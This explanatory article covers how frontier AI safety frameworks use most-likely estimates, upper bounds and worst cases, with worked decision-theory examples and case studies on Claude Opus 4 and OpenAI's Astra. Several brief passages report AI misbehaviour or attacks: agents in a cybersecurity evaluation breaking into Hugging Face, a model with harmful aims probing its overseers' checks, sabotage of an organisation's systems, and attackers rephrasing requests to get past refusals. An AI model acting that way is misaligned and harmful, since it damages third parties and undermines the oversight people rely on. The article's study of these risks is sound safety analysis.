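# Most-likely estimates and worst-case bounds in frontier AI safety frameworks

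## What is the difference between a central estimate, an upper bound and a worst case?

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish assessments of whether those models could contribute to a catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon. No such catastrophe has happened yet, so assessors have no past cases to count and rely on judgement. They report either what they think is most probable or how bad things could be given what they cannot rule out.

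Two statements from 2026 illustrate the difference. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) concludes that "risks are low for each of our priority threat models". OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), which discusses a forthcoming model called Astra, states that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". A model has such capabilities, roughly, if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended computer systems and build working attacks on them without human help.

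The two companies were answering different questions. Anthropic gave its overall judgement of how much danger there is. OpenAI reported that its evidence was too weak to exclude something. Both kinds of statement can be true of the same model. Suppose an assessor sees a 20% chance that a model has crossed some danger line. The model is then probably below the line, yet an assessor who wants to be 95% sure cannot rule out that it is above. OpenAI's August announcement gave no probability, so readers could not tell whether the company thought the crossing likely or remote. (On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company concluded that Astra does meet the threshold.)

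The statements also differ in whether they describe capability or risk. A capability is something a model can do. Risk also depends on who can use the model, what they want, and which safeguards are in place, so a very capable model may carry a low risk.

### The documents

A frontier AI safety framework is a developer's published policy on which AI capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

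These frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. One way to reach Critical is to be able to help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. A developer rules out a threshold by showing with enough confidence that a model falls below it.

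In a risk report, a developer periodically rates the catastrophic risk from its models and gives its reasons. Anthropic's February report covers four kinds of catastrophic risk. It assesses the company's safeguards as well as its models' abilities, and it includes models that only Anthropic's staff use. The company expects to publish a new report every three to six months.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

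### The terms

Suppose criminals are planning a cyberattack with the help of an AI model. An assessor believes there is a 60% chance that the attack does no damage, a 30% chance that it costs the victims $10 million and a 10% chance that it costs them $1 billion.

A central estimate is a figure from the middle of what the assessor believes, and there is more than one way to pick it. The most likely value, or mode, is the value with the highest probability, which here is zero. The median is the value that splits the probability in half. It is also zero here, because zero has more than half of the probability. The expected value, or mean, is the average over all possibilities, weighted by probability. Here it is 0.6 × $0 + 0.3 × $10 million + 0.1 × $1 billion = $103 million. No outcome on the list costs that much, but it is roughly what an insurer would pay out per attack over a great many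 similar attacks.

So "central estimate" could mean zero or $103 million, and a writer has to specify which. Some do, as in the heading "Expected harm from known misalignment is low" in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026 edition). Misalignment here means, roughly, that a model acts on aims or reasoning its developers would reject.

An upper bound is a figure that the assessor believes the true value does not exceed, at a stated level of confidence. Without that level, a reader cannot tell how likely the true value is to exceed the bound. For the cyberattack, the same beliefs give an upper bound of $10 million at 90% confidence and $1 billion at 95%.

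A worst-case scenario describes a very bad outcome, such as attackers shutting down every hospital in a region for a month. It doesn't indicate how likely that outcome is unless someone attaches a probability. Worse outcomes may also be possible that its author didn't think of. Planners who have to buy generators or train staff often prefer a reasonable worst case, which is a severe scenario they choose after excluding the most extreme and implausible ones. How much to exclude is a matter of judgement, so planners may disagree.

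A cautious assumption is an input that an analyst deliberately sets to overstate the risk when the truth is unknown. For example, developers train models to refuse dangerous questions, and a refusal does not show whether the model could have answered correctly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the test results published with the model's release, therefore counts refusals as correct answers. On a 60-question test of the practical know-how behind biological weapons, this raised Astra's score from 63.33% to 90%, above the expert mark of 80%. On a test of repairing faulty laboratory protocols, it raised the score only from 41.36% to 45.37%, still below the expert mark of 54%.

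The protocol result is more informative than the 90% score, because the model fell short even when OpenAI credited it with every question it had declined. On the test with the 90% score, Astra's real score could lie anywhere from 63% to 90%. OpenAI calls the adjusted score a "conservative upper bound on performance", which is fair for performance on that one test as OpenAI ran it. The score does not bound what the model could do with better prompting or further training, which is why the company describes its tests as a lower bound on capability.

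### Uncertainty about the world and chance within it

Even someone who knew for certain that a developer's models cause a catastrophe at a rate of 1 in 10,000 per year could not say whether one will happen next year. That uncertainty is due to chance, and further study cannot remove it while the models and safeguards stay the same. In practice, nobody knows the rate either, but better tests and more research can reduce the uncertainty about it.

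Experience reduces uncertainty about the annual rate of catastrophe very slowly. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, then 99.99% of years pass without a catastrophe. If it is 3 in 1,000, thirty times higher, then 99.7% of years do. A developer's clean record is therefore almost no help in telling which rate is correct.

An assessor therefore has to consider a range of possible rates, some more plausible than others. Central estimates and upper bounds both summarise that range. The upper bound applies to how often catastrophes happen, not to how many people one of them would kill.

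To give the chance of a catastrophe next year as a single number, the assessor has to average over all the rates that might be true, weighting each by its probability. For rates this low, the result is very close to the expected value of the rate.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an assessor estimates the yearly rate of catastrophe from one developer's models. The assessor's median is 1 in 10,000. The 95th percentile is 3 in 1,000, meaning that the assessor is 95% sure the true rate is no higher than that. The 95th percentile is therefore 30 times the median.

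Suppose also that the assessor's uncertainty is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. The true rate is then as likely to be more than ten times the median as less than a tenth of it. Plotted on an ordinary scale, the distribution rises steeply to a peak near zero and then falls away in a long tail to the right. Distributions like this arise naturally when a risk is the product of several uncertain factors, such as the chances that somebody attempts an attack, that the model gives real help and that the safeguards fail.

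One number, the spread parameter σ, describes how wide the uncertainty is. On a bell curve, 95% of the probability lies below the point 1.645 standard deviations above the middle. That point has to correspond to a factor of 30, so:

σ = ln(30) / 1.645 = 3.401 / 1.645 ≈ 2.07

The standard formulas for a lognormal distribution then give the other two figures:

Expected value = median × exp(σ²/2) = 1 in 10,000 × exp(2.14) ≈ 8.5 in 10,000

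Most-likely value = median × exp(−σ²) = 1 in 10,000 × exp(−4.27) ≈ 1.4 in a million

| Figure | Yearly rate | Chance that the true rate is higher |
|---|---|---|
| Most-likely value | 1.4 in a million | 98% |
| Median | 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| Expected value | 8.5 in 10,000 | 15% |
| Upper bound at 95% confidence | 3 in 1,000 | 5% |

All four figures describe the same set of beliefs, held by one assessor. The expected value is about 600 times the most-likely value, so someone could alarm or reassure the public by choosing which figure to report, without stating anything false.

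The expected value is so high because errors in the two directions do not cancel. A true rate of ten times the median is higher by 9 in 10,000, while a tenth of the median is lower by only 0.9 in 10,000, so the two average about five times the median. Rates in the far tail raise the expected value even more. About two thirds of it comes from the 5% of probability above the upper bound, and about 2% comes from the whole lower half of the distribution.

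The most-likely value is low for a different reason. Half of the probability lies between zero and 1 in 10,000, and the other half is spread over the much wider range above, so the curve peaks near the bottom. This makes "most likely" ambiguous for risks of this kind. An assessor who asks which order of magnitude is most probable will answer 1 in 10,000, while one who asks which exact rate is most probable will answer 1.4 in a million. Both answers are correct, though they differ by a factor of about 70.

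Skewness matters little when the uncertainty is small. If the 95th percentile were 3 in 10,000 instead of 3 in 1,000, with the median unchanged, the expected value would be about 1.25 in 10,000 and the most-likely value about 0.64 in 10,000. That factor-of-two difference would change few decisions. But catastrophic risks from AI are new and poorly measured, so the wider distribution is more realistic for them.

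### Three confusions

People often mistake a scenario for a forecast. Anthropic's February report discusses sabotage, in which a model with access to an organisation's systems tampers with them or with the organisation's decisions. Anthropic gives priority to versions of this threat that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. That figure describes how severe the sabotage would be if it happened. The company treats the likelihood of sabotage separately, since it depends on how capable the models are and how closely humans check their work, and rates the current risk "very low but not negligible". A newspaper that reported a 50% increase in the danger of global catastrophe would be presenting a description of severity as a prediction. Detail makes this error more tempting, because each added detail makes a scenario easier to picture but cannot make it more probable.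 The opposite error is to dismiss a scenario as unlikely when a planner chose it to test whether the hospital generators would last.

Reading an upper bound as an estimate overstates the risk. If the catastrophe in the worked example would kill a million people, the expected toll is about 850 deaths a year, but the upper bound gives 3,000. It also distorts comparisons. A well-studied hazard with the same death toll and a known rate of 1 in 1,000 is slightly worse than the AI risk by expected value, but the AI risk looks three times worse by upper bound because people know less about it. People make the same mistake with words when they take "cannot rule out" to mean "has". Anyone who reported on 7 August that Astra had critical cyber capabilities made this mistake. The August announcement did not support that claim, although the evidence OpenAI gathered over the following weeks did.

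The opposite error is to treat a most-likely value as assurance about the tail. If an assessor tells the public only that the most probable rate is 1.4 in a million, the statement is true but nearly useless, because the same assessor is 98% sure that the real rate is higher. Readers also can't work out how large the risk is from that figure. A second risk could have the same most-likely value but much narrower uncertainty, with a 95th percentile only three times its median. Its expected value would be about 2.7 in a million, some 300 times lower than in the worked example.

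## Which decisions need which number?

Suppose the developer in the worked example can buy a safeguard for $50 million a year that removes 90% of the chance of a catastrophe. The catastrophe would cost $100 billion. If its yearly probability is p, the safeguard prevents an average of 0.9 × p × $100 billion in losses each year, so it pays for itself when:

p > $50 million / (0.9 × $100 billion) ≈ 5.6 in 10,000

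The assessor's most-likely value (1.4 in a million) and median (1 in 10,000) are below this break-even point, while the expected value (8.5 in 10,000) and the 95th percentile (3 in 1,000) are above it. The developer could therefore justify either buying the safeguard or refusing it from the same beliefs, depending on which number it used.

The expected value is the right figure if the aim is to keep average losses low. By that figure, the safeguard prevents about $76 million of losses a year for $50 million. Under the lognormal distribution, the assessor is about 80% sure that the true rate is below break-even, where the safeguard costs more than it saves. It is still worth buying, because the losses it prevents in the other 20% of cases are large enough to bring the average above its price.

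### Four decision rules

No rule for choosing under uncertainty is best in every situation, as Dominitz and Manski (2025) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) describes three prominent rules: maximising expected value, maximin and minimax regret. Safety regulators often use a fourth, a cap on the probability of harm.

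Maximising expected value means choosing the option with the best average result, so it requires the mean. But to calculate the mean, the assessor has to supply probabilities for extreme cases that nobody has observed. If the assessor treated every rate above the 95th percentile as exactly 3 in 1,000, the expected value would fall to 4.4 in 10,000 and the safeguard would no longer be worthwhile. The decision therefore depends on the top 5% of the distribution, where there is the least evidence.

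Under maximin, the decision-maker picks the option whose worst result is least bad. The rule needs no probabilities. If the worst case is a catastrophe rate of 3 in 1,000, average losses are $300 million a year without the safeguard and $80 million with it, including its price, so the developer buys it. But if the worst case is the catastrophe itself, the developer doesn't buy it. The safeguard makes a catastrophe less likely but not impossible, so buying it adds $50 million to a worst-case loss of $100 billion. Critics usually complain that maximin ignores how likely the worst case is and everything else that might happen.

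Regret is the difference between what a choice yields and what the best choice would have yielded in the same circumstances. To minimise the largest regret, a decision-maker needs both ends of the range of plausible rates. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) discusses a doctor who must either monitor a patient or treat aggressively, and who knows only a range for the probability of illness. To minimise the largest regret, the doctor treats aggressively if the midpoint of the range is above break-even. The same rule applies to the safeguard. If the rate could be anything from zero to 3 in 1,000, the midpoint is 1.5 in 1,000, which is above break-even, so the developer buys the safeguard.

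A flaw of minimax regret is that adding an option the developer will reject can change its choice between the others. Buying the safeguard wastes $50 million if the rate is zero, and not buying it costs an extra $220 million on average if the rate is 3 in 1,000, so buying has the smaller maximum regret. Suppose the developer could also take a reckless option, such as selling the model in more countries with no safeguard, which gains $200 million if the rate is zero and loses $600 million on average if it is 3 in 1,000. The maximum regret from buying the safeguard rises to $250 million, because at a rate of zero the developer could have gained the $200 million and kept the $50 million. The maximum regret from doing nothing is still $220 million, so the developer now does nothing, even though it rejects the reckless option, which has a maximum regret of $520 million.

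Caps on risk are common in other industries. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites US aviation, where failures that prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. When the true rate is uncertain, an assessor needs an upper bound to check it against a cap. Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that the yearly rate of catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000. If the 95% upper bound is 3 in 1,000 without a safeguard and 3 in 10,000 with it, the developer meets the cap only with the safeguard.

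A cap's weakness is that it does not reflect how far beyond the limit the true value could be. In the worked example, if the true rate exceeds the 95% bound, it averages about 11 in 1,000, nearly four times the bound. Banking regulators met this problem with value-at-risk, the loss that a bank's trading should not exceed at a stated level of confidence. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the Basel Committee (2016), which sets international banking standards, replaced it with expected shortfall, the average loss beyond that threshold. Paul Embrechts, a mathematician at ETH Zürich, had objected in *Mooted VAR substitute cannot be back-tested, says top quant* that banks cannot properly check expected shortfall against past results. AI developers have no past catastrophes to check any figure against, so his objection gives them little reason to prefer the cap.

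### Common decisions

To rank risks, assessors should use expected values and calculate them the same way for each risk. If the biology team makes cautious assumptions and the cybersecurity team makes best guesses, biological risks may rank highest for that reason alone. Koessler and colleagues argue that common units, such as expected deaths, let a company divide its safety budget consistently. Upper bounds help identify where more research could change the ranking, since a bound far above the estimate means the risk could be much larger than estimated.

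To trigger a precaution, a decision-maker needs the probability that the danger is real, and has to compare it with the costs of the two possible errors. Dominitz and Manski derive the break-even probability for their doctor, and it applies to any yes-or-no precaution:

Break-even probability = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should take precautions once there is a 20% chance that a model has crossed a danger line. A developer that takes precautions until it is 95% sure a model is below the line is behaving as if a miss were 19 times as bad, which puts the threshold at 5%. Acting on whichever answer is more likely means waiting until the probability passes 50%, which is right only when the two errors are equally bad.

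AI developers rarely state such ratios. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers mostly use capability thresholds in place of the likelihood and severity of harm, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 0% on stating its risk tolerance in numbers. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues thought that companies mostly considered whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and neglected how likely that harm was. They warned that this can make thresholds too strict, since attackers may lack access to the model or society may have improved its defences.

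The choice between a most-likely estimate and a worst-case bound costs the most money when a developer is deciding how large a safeguard should be. The table shows the most the developer would pay per year for the safeguard using each figure.

| Basis for the decision | Rate used | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| Most-likely value | 1.4 in a million | $0.13 million |
| Median | 1 in 10,000 | $9 million |
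| Expected value | 8.5 in 10,000 | $76 million |
| Minimax regret, rates from zero to 3 in 1,000 | 1.5 in 1,000 | $135 million |
| Maximin, with 3 in 1,000 as the worst rate | 3 in 1,000 | $270 million |

A developer who pays $200 million for this safeguard spends $124 million more than the safeguard saves on average, and that money could have reduced other risks. Some decisions don't require a probability. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) gives the example of a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion, which is worth adopting whatever the odds. The safeguard is harder to judge because the plausible rates lie on both sides of break-even.

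A decision about whether to release a model can use both an upper bound on risk and an expected value. Koessler and colleagues report that UK nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Many industries use two such limits and require risks between them to be reduced until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. An AI developer using this system would check an upper bound against the higher limit and, below that limit, use expected values to decide how much more to spend on reducing risk. Koessler and colleagues think such limits should inform a release decision but not determine it, because estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable.

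Comparing a risk with the benefits forgone requires the same kind of figure on both sides. Without the safeguard, release causes expected losses of $85 million a year, or $300 million at the 95% bound. Suppose withholding the model would forgo an average of $200 million in benefits. Comparing the averages favours release, while comparing the bound on losses with the average benefit favours withholding. But the benefits are uncertain too, and if their upper bound is $1 billion, comparing the two bounds favours release again.

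### When a precaution can be undone

False alarms tend to do little harm when a developer can reverse its response to them, for example by lifting an unnecessary restriction a month later. Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is irreversible once the public has downloaded them.

Suppose a free study will reveal the true rate of catastrophe in three months, and the developer can pay for the safeguard by the quarter. Committing to the safeguard for the whole year now gains the developer about $26 million on average over that year, compared with never having it. Waiting unprotected for the study, then buying only if the rate is above break-even, gains $43 million. Buying now and canceling if the rate is below break-even gains $50 million, so the option to cancel nearly doubles the value of buying now.

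Some precautions are much harder to reverse than others. Delaying a medical system may lead to deaths that a later release cannot undo, and a company that pauses may permanently lose its position to a less careful rival. Waiting for better evidence also has downsides, and Sunstein points out that the lack of information that makes delay attractive also makes those downsides hard to calculate.

### Attackers look for the weakest point

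Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request in 999 of 1,000 possible phrasings. Someone who picks one phrasing at random has a 0.1% chance of getting an answer, but an attacker who tries them all is certain to get one. The likely outcome moves towards the worst one when an attacker is trying to bring it about. For ordinary users, then, a developer needs to know how common gaps in the model's refusals are, but for attackers it needs to know whether a gap exists and how much effort it takes to find.

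The US Department of Homeland Security treated terrorists' decisions as random events in its 2006 assessment of bioterrorism. Two years later, the National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* criticised this and recommended treating terrorists as intelligent adversaries who adapt to the defences they see. In one of its proposed models, the government invests in defences, the terrorists observe them and choose the attack that does the most damage, and the government then limits the damage with what it has already bought. The aim is to choose the defences that minimise the largest expected damage.

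Assuming that attackers choose the most damaging route, rather than a random one, can reorder priorities. Suppose three routes of attack would cause expected damage of $10 million, $20 million and $300 million. If attackers chose at random, the average damage would be $110 million, and cutting the damage from the $300 million route to $10 million would save about $97 million. If they chose the most damaging route, the same work would save $280 million, because they would switch to the $20 million route. Defending against either of the smaller routes first would then save nothing.

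This argument justifies assuming the worst only about what attackers will choose. The committee's model still averages over chance events, such as whether a pathogen survives in the open air. Attackers also have limited money and skill. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Background on Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) criticized threat assessments for concentrating on worst-case scenarios and paying little attention to real adversaries. The committee's model can address that criticism, because analysts enter the attackers' resources as limits on what the attackers can do.

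AI systems could be adversaries themselves. Developers are not trying to produce a model with harmful aims, so the chance of getting one depends on how common such models are among those that training could produce. Once a model with harmful aims exists, it may search for gaps in its overseers' checks as a human attacker would.

### Arguments for worst-case reasoning

AI safety researchers also assume the worst for reasons unrelated to attackers, one of which comes from engineering. Cryptographers design systems as if someone intercepts every message, because a design that survives this will also work in easier conditions. They aren't predicting that this will happen, so the assumption can be sound even if it is unlikely to be true.

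Other reasons do concern probability. If a system has a hundred independent ways to fail, each may seem far-fetched at 1%, but the chance of at least one failure is 63%. An analyst who lists only known risks will also underestimate the total if most surprises are unpleasant. Dominitz and Manski account for surprises by giving unlisted possibilities a weight between 0 and 1 and setting limits on how the options would compare if one of them occurred. Suppose that release looks $20 million better than delay on the known risks, but delay would be at least $3 billion better in the event of a surprise. With a weight of 0.01, surprises add at least $30 million to the value of delay relative to release, which outweighs release's advantage on the known risks. Critics can then dispute the weight or the $3 billion, which is more productive than arguing about caution in general.

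The philosophical case for planning around the worst case is strongest when nobody can assign probabilities. Sunstein describes a choice with unknown odds, posed by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A leads either to winning $100 or to being shot, and option B leads either to winning $50 or to a slap on the wrist. Most people would take B. Gardiner, following John Rawls, recommends maximin, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, when three conditions hold: reliable probabilities are unavailable, the decision-maker cares little about the gains given up, and the worst outcome of the rejected option is unacceptable. He adds that the threat must be realistic.

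The precautionary principle is the best-known legal expression of this attitude, though its versions differ greatly. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread Declaration of 1998, by a group of scientists, officials and activists, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies precautionary reasoning to AI and argues that a possible catastrophe justifies regulation even without conclusive evidence.

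### Arguments against it

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) objects that the strong form of the principle "leads in no direction at all". Regulation and inaction both create risks, so a requirement to avoid every risk of harm rules out both. The objection is much weaker against the Rio version, which only prevents governments from using uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. Sunstein also accepts that it makes sense to spend money to prevent a small chance of disaster.

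How well the objection works for AI depends on whether both options could end in catastrophe. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers a proposed treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence. It lists human extinction as the consequence of wrongly continuing. For wrongly halting, it lists lost benefits and the danger of falling behind countries that ignore the treaty. Given those consequences, maximin clearly favours halting. But if falling behind could also end in catastrophe, the rule gives no clear answer.

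Sunstein (2019) argues in *Maximin* that the maximin rule is generally "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" but is attractive under four conditions. In two of them, the worst outcome is so bad or so probable that ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already justify eliminating it, so maximin adds little. The other two are that very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones, and that uncertainty is too deep for anyone to assign probabilities.

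Sunstein's 2024 article examines that deep uncertainty more closely. He thinks it is real but rare, since regulators can usually at least say that a probability lies within some range. He also doubts that people often care little about what they give up, and notes that eliminating the worst cases of AI would sacrifice large gains in health, safety and income. A society that spent heavily on every imaginable catastrophe might have nothing left for terrible but less severe hazards that are 90% likely. Even so, he considers strong protective measures reasonable when a catastrophe has unknown probability and waiting would be imprudent. He and Gardiner disagree mostly about how often the conditions for maximin hold.

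Tiny probabilities of vast harm cause problems for expected values as well as for maximin. Suppose someone claims that an experiment has a 1 in 10 billion chance of ending humanity, which would otherwise have 10 million billion descendants. The expected toll is a million lives. No evidence could distinguish 1 in 10 billion from 1 in 10 trillion, so whoever imagines the largest harm wins the argument. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds a similar effect in an economic model in which a planner acts for society. The planner would give up a substantial share of consumption to remove even a long-run extinction risk that seems almost negligible, especially if the planner discounts the future only slightly and expects AI to bring fast growth.

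One reply is to ignore any probability below some cut-off, but then a developer could divide a serious risk into a thousand small ones and ignore them all. Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic avoids a fixed cut-off, but Sunstein observes that anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already judged its probability. A better reply is to count remote benefits as well as remote harms. AI might also have a tiny chance of bringing enormous gains, and an analyst who leaves them out has decided the result in advance.

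The objection has little force against the safeguard in the worked example. The example's expected value of 8.5 in 10,000 is higher than the yearly risk of death that UK nuclear regulators call unacceptable for a member of the public. The calculation also counts only a $100 billion loss and leaves out future generations.

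## When do company safety frameworks act on what they cannot rule out?

Company frameworks rarely state how probable a danger must be before the company acts on it. They use "can", "plausible" or "likely", and the choice of word determines how much doubt is enough to trigger a safeguard.

### What the frameworks require

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, pairs each capability threshold with the safeguards it calls for. For example, once a model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, its developer should make a "strong argument" that small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The developer has to show that its model is safe enough, even if nobody has shown that it is dangerous.

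However, Anthropic proposes this standard for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to meeting it alone. It plans to maintain particular safeguards, such as classifiers (programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content). Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. The company thinks outside bodies should eventually judge such arguments for all developers.

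The policy requires more evidence to trigger some thresholds than others. The sabotage threshold applies once it is "plausible" that AI systems with extensive access could do the damage described, while the novel weapons threshold applies to systems that "can" replace scarce human experts. A model with a 20% chance of having each ability would arguably meet the first threshold but not the second.

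OpenAI also defines its thresholds by what a model can do. A model with Critical ability needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. To release it, OpenAI has to judge that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In the April 2025 version of its framework, severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI does not set a numerical limit on the probability of such harm.

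In the 2025 versions of its framework, Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each of its Critical Capability Levels. A model that reaches the alert threshold might reach the critical level before the next round of tests, so the company assesses how close the model is and plans a response. The gap between the two levels is a safety margin, which works only if models improve by less than that amount from one round of tests to the next.

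Meta's February 2025 framework set a much higher bar for its strictest response, which was to halt development. The model had to "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so Meta would have to conclude both that the model makes the scenario possible and that attackers could not bring it about by other means.

xAI did publish a number. In its August 2025 framework, it aimed for its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about subjects such as biological weapons. But this is a rate of behaviour in a test, and the chance of a catastrophe could be high or low at the same rate, since attackers can keep rephrasing a question.

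### Lists without totals

Each of these companies built its framework around particular dangers. Collman, Rogero and Brewer argued in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025) that nobody can tell from such a list how much total risk a developer is taking. The three wrote the paper in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and they think disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence.

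Their point about totals holds whether or not one shares that view. If a developer accepts any danger with less than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this year, it would accept four independent dangers of 0.5% each. Its total risk would then be about 2%, not counting dangers that nobody has identified.

Collman and colleagues want developers to estimate the risk from known and unknown dangers, before and after safeguards, and to stop when the total exceeds the expected benefits. None of the five frameworks they reviewed set up a process for producing such estimates. Anthropic had promised to make a compelling case that it was not overlooking any threat that posed substantial risk, but it left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because it did not understand the danger well enough. Collman and colleagues would have accepted a claim that the risk from these models was below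 some stated percentage, but they did not accept ignorance as a reason to leave that risk out.

They also objected that companies treat test results as facts about models. In February 2025 Google DeepMind committed not to make a model generally available until a governance body had approved a safety case for each critical capability level the model had reached. In practice, this covers only the levels the company believes the model has reached, so if the tests miss a dangerous ability, nobody has to write a safety case for it. A requirement to act until the company has ruled out the ability is less vulnerable to this mistake, though it still depends on how hard the testers tried to find it.

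Companies could reply that any total would be a guess and that critics would attack it. Collman and colleagues answer that the purpose is to expose the guess to criticism. They add that NASA publishes both its estimates of catastrophic failure and the limits at which it would halt. NASA can base its estimates partly on component tests, while AI developers have little comparable data. Even so, outsiders could use a rough figure to see whether a company is tolerating a risk of something like 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, which they currently cannot learn from the frameworks.

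The December 2025 scores in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* support much of this criticism. Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit, assessed 12 companies against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and most scored near zero on committing to look for dangers they had not already identified.

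A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could improve a lot by copying one another. They would gain less on analysing and evaluating risk, where the combined best is only 39%. The scores measure written commitments, not how well companies keep them.

Anthropic's policy now addresses part of the criticism by requiring risk reports to include an overall assessment and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) says these reports "quantify risk", but the policy does not require a probability, and the company gives its overall ratings in words.

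### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, a stricter set of safeguards it had designed for models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. It applied them because it could no longer clearly rule out that Opus 4 was such a model, though it had not concluded that Opus 4 was one.

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force when the company assessed Opus 4, a model could keep the ordinary safeguards only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. The policy had no intermediate category, so a model that might have crossed the threshold got the same safeguards as one that had. Anthropic therefore did not need to estimate the probability that Opus 4 had crossed it. The company did have to check whether the model needed even stronger safeguards,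 and it concluded that Opus 4 was below the next threshold.

The new measures included classifiers, tighter security and rewards for outsiders who found ways around a model's safeguards (jailbreaks). When Anthropic rewrote the policy, it said the costs to its operations had been "reasonable" (Anthropic, 2026). Classifiers can also block legitimate research, and Anthropic exempts some trusted users from them.

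More research did not settle whether the precaution had been necessary. Anthropic's models eventually passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could not argue strongly that the risk was low. But a model can pass those tests without being much use to someone in a laboratory, so the results were not strong evidence of high risk either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, which also gave ambiguous results. By the time such a study finishes, more powerful models are available.

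By September 2026, Anthropic was willing to conclude that a newer model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon, as its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports. Anthropic already had suitable safeguards by then, which counts in favour of having acted early but does not show that Opus 4 itself needed them.

### Astra

OpenAI acted within days of receiving worrying test results. It had already begun to tighten its controls when it announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It did not give a probability.

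OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that did not meet the new security requirements. It introduced isolated test environments and restricted Astra's access to networks and tools. It also set up automated monitors to read Astra's written reasoning whenever it worked as an agent, including during training, and to trigger a security response to risky behaviour.

Later tests produced stronger evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen those flaws in its training data, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system from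 an ordinary user account. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold, making it the first model the company had placed at that level.

OpenAI took 25 days to get from "cannot rule out" to a firm answer about cyberattacks, while Anthropic's uncertainty about biological weapons lasted far longer. Much of the difference is that cyber ability is easier to test. Engineers can have a model attack a test computer in an afternoon, and a successful attack proves that it has the ability. Nobody can safely run the equivalent test with a biological weapon, so researchers have to infer the ability from partial tasks.

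OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, but not all of this was due to the cyber finding. The company also paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, because agents in an earlier cybersecurity evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved in that incident. OpenAI held back some larger training runs for longer while it set stricter requirements, and restarted the main one on 28 August.

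The precautions also burdened users. OpenAI warned that its safety checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity work, and it initially limited advanced cybersecurity use to a small group of testers. If Astra had turned out to be below the threshold, OpenAI could have lifted these restrictions but could not have recovered the lost weeks.

### Anthropic's AI research threshold

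One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI systems that automate research, including research on AI. Automated AI research could speed up progress so much that every other danger arrives sooner. Under version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic meets this threshold if its models become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably relate to automation.

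Doubling the pace means fitting two years of normal progress into one. If models would normally improve ninefold in a year by some measure, they would have to improve 81-fold in the same time. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily double the pace.

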